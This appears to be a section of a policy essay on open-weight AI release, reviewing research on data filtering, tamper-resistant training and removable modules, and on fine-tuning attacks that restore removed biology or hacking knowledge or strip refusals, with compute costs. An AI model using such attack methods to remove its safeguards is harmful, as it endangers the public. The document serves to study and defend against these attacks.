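Researchers need public weights mainly when they must be able to work without a developer's approval or pass their models on to others. Such work rarely needs the newest model. AuditBench used a version of Llama that was more than a year old, and Khilar used a model from 2019. Safety research is therefore a good reason to publish some capable models, including large ones, but it does little to justify publishing the strongest model on launch day, since a delay of a few months would make little difference to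 most of these researchers.

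## Experiments in making open weights safer to publish

Researchers have also used open models to study the main danger of publishing them, which is that anyone with the weights can undo a model's safeguards. A developer can try to prevent this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the safeguards to survive later fine-tuning, or confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that it removes before release. Filtering the training data has worked best so far, but even that has not stopped an attacker with suitable data and a small computing budget.

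### Leaving the material out

A filter has to act before training, so testing one properly means training models from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents related to biological threats. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents pass and need no further checks.
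2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges related to biological threats.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training documents.

On questions that made the models judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology.

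The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards, which earlier attacks had undone within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing biology knowledge. It did quickly undo a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles harmful material, so ordinary users could remove that safeguard by accident while adapting a model to their work.

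An attack of 10,000 steps is still small, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the research dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. That dataset was a fairly harmless stand-in, and a dangerous one might take more expertise to build, but nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

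### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts if they are supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

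The team suggests that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the document could read it. This is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a model that searches the web, compares dozens of papers and explains them to a novice. A filtered model may also be worse at finding the right papers, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

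The team also added false biology to the filtered models' training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone would. But this often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

### Larger models and the price of undoing a filter

Two later studies found that filtering removes more unwanted knowledge as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge. The method worked even with imperfect labels. They warn that filtering should not be a developer's only safeguard, partly because their filter finds text about a dangerous subject, which isn't always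 the text that teaches a dangerous skill.

Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, while results for other proteins barely changed. The smallest models lost little because they had been poor at viral proteins to begin with.

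Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. At the largest size, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) and cost $47 to $79. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that might protect a language model. The paper concludes that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data.

Undoing the filter takes more compute for larger models. Training the 3-billion-weight model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and undoing the filter took 0.25% to 0.4% of that. If that share held for a language model that cost $100 million to train, an attacker would need roughly $250,000 to $420,000. At the one-in-1,800 ratio from *Deep Ignorance*, they would need about $55,000.

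These are crude extrapolations, and the evidence conflicts on how the share changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that it grew, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that it shrank in text models. Any of these sums would deter a hobbyist, but none would stop the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, who had at least a million dollars and could give the restored model to the hobbyist.

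### Training safeguards to resist

Most open models are not filtered this strictly and rely on refusals, so researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One early method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack does less damage. Teams proposing such defences often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred steps.

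Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models, five of which had special defences, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refused or useless) to 1 (fully helpful). An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge poses little threat.

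Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the TAR model was already much less useful before any attack. It scored about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model, and only 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

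The defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, when tuned for this attack, cut one model's harmfulness score afterwards from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong attack, every defended model in that experiment still scored at least 0.82. So this kind of training may protect a company that fine-tunes on a dataset with a few bad examples, but it offers very little protection against someone trying to remove the model's refusals.

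These methods fail where filtering partly succeeds, most likely because safety training mainly changes how readily a model uses knowledge that remains in its weights. An attacker only has to make that knowledge accessible again, but would have to train a filtered model on the missing information.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also disadvantages honest users, because a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as an attacker. A developer could train one model with the material and another without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get both models from one run. The researchers are mainly from the technology company AE Studio and from Anthropic.

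Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. The module always learns from it, but in the main experiment the core learned from only about half of the batches of sensitive text. On general text, the core usually works alone, but a random module is switched on a fifth of the time so that the core learns to work with or without one. The developer can then delete the virology module to remove the model's knowledge of virology.

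The main experiment used models with about 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The sensitive subjects made up 1% of the training text. The modular model nearly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the computing. Its results also stayed close to those of filtering in tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

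The team's most complete figures come from a smaller experiment with children's stories, in which harmless topics such as alien encounters stood in for dangerous subjects. A score of 0.77 means that the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model does after 77% of its training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
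| Modular training | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. This matters less in larger models, where specialised knowledge accounts for more of the performance.

Modular training had a clear advantage when half the labels were missing, as they might be in a real collection of web text. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology papers in the general data, and the score on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for modular training. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled papers on the subject.

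The fivefold saving applies to a developer that wants five versions. A developer that wants a full version for vetted users and a public version without the dangerous knowledge would save about half, and one that never wants that knowledge would save nothing over filtering. The two-version case is the most relevant to open weights because a developer using modules could in principle sell the complete model and publish the core, unlike Anthropic, whose Mythos and Fable share the same weights.

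Nobody has tested that yet. Roland and colleagues suggest open-weight release as a possible use, but their attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what *Deep Ignorance* used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predict text rather than what the models can do, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited this work in his July 2026 reply on open weights, he said only that such methods may be promising.

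### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Modular training has to start from scratch, so it doesn't help a developer with a finished model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) from Shanghai AI Laboratory try to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that is already trained. They add eight new experts to each expert layer of a mixture-of-experts model, train the model to send hazardous text to the new experts, and remove them. A light cleanup then suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

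They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on sensitive biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 43.2% |
| Cut out, then cleaned up | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, which are then cut out | 42.8% | 27.3% |
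| Fine-tuned after the experts are gone | 63.0% | 35.9% |

The paper emphasises the 42.8%, which is far better than the 78.3% that the best rival method reached after the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. But the 42.8% applies to a developer that finishes its own training before removing the experts. Someone who downloads the stripped model has no such experts to absorb the knowledge, so the last row is a better guide to what happens after publication. In that test, ordinary fine-tuning on data without any life sciences raised the biology score back to 63.0%, almost exactly what it was before the cleanup. The same thing happened with a second model, Intern-S2, though a third, Gemma 4, recovered less.

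Removing the experts therefore seems to have a modest lasting effect, but most of the cleanup is temporary. The team did not try deliberately hostile fine-tuning. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test.

### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

These methods work best on knowledge that a model can't deduce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. Even a very capable model can't deduce the result of a particular experiment if the paper is left out of its training data. The team argues that filtering works poorly against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

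Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model that can write and repair programs can read an unfamiliar program, notice a mistake, run a test and learn from the error message. It doesn't need to have seen the flaw before, because the information it needs is in the target's code. Filtered biology models showed the same weakness when the prompt contained the answer, but in hacking it is normal to work from information found along the way. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. To filter out that ability, a developer might have to remove much of the programming material from the training data, which would leave a model few people would want.

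The cybersecurity results above don't contradict this. Jin and colleagues asked their models questions about hacking but didn't have them attack anything, and none of their four tests of general ability measured programming. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on 40 million tokens of research papers, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of code. Deleting the module removes what it learned from those papers, but a larger model built the same way might still be able to use what its core learned to find security flaws. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

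When Jin and colleagues removed sensitive biology from Intern-S2, the model also got worse at ordinary biology and health questions. It scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version that got only the cleanup. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for whole fields than for narrow scientific topics, which makes it hard to remove only the dangerous part of a subject.

### What a developer can claim

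A developer that has filtered its training data can claim that the model lacks certain knowledge, name the test that shows this, and state how much retraining it took to restore the knowledge. It should report the amount of retraining as a measure of the effort the attack required, along with the data the attack used. If it has tested this, the developer can also claim that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material doesn't restore the knowledge, which may be the most useful assurance for a company that downloads the model to build a product.

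The claim covers only the attacks that the developer tried. Casper and colleagues list several other ways to change a model that researchers have not yet tested properly against these defences, including merging it with another model, removing some of its weights and compressing it. They also ask how well filters work across languages and on images, and whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless. Most of the experiments here used models with a few billion weights or fewer, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions or more.

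Before deciding on a release, the developer still needs a worst-case fine-tuning test, which should include training the model on the data that was filtered out. OpenAI ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss before releasing it, but did not try putting back the biology data it had filtered out. If the restored model stays below the developer's limit for dangerous ability, the developer can publish the weights, and the filter provides some extra margin. If the restored model exceeds the limit, the filter only delays the first person to restore it, who could then share the result. The developer would have to argue that nobody with the money, skill and data will bother, or that anyone who does will keep the result private, and I don't think a developer can know either.

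The claim is weakest for hacking. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals, and no published experiment shows that filtering or removable modules can remove the hacking ability from a strong coding model while leaving it good at coding. A developer with such a model has to decide whether to publish the weights based on what the model can do without its safeguards and how well defenders have prepared for it.
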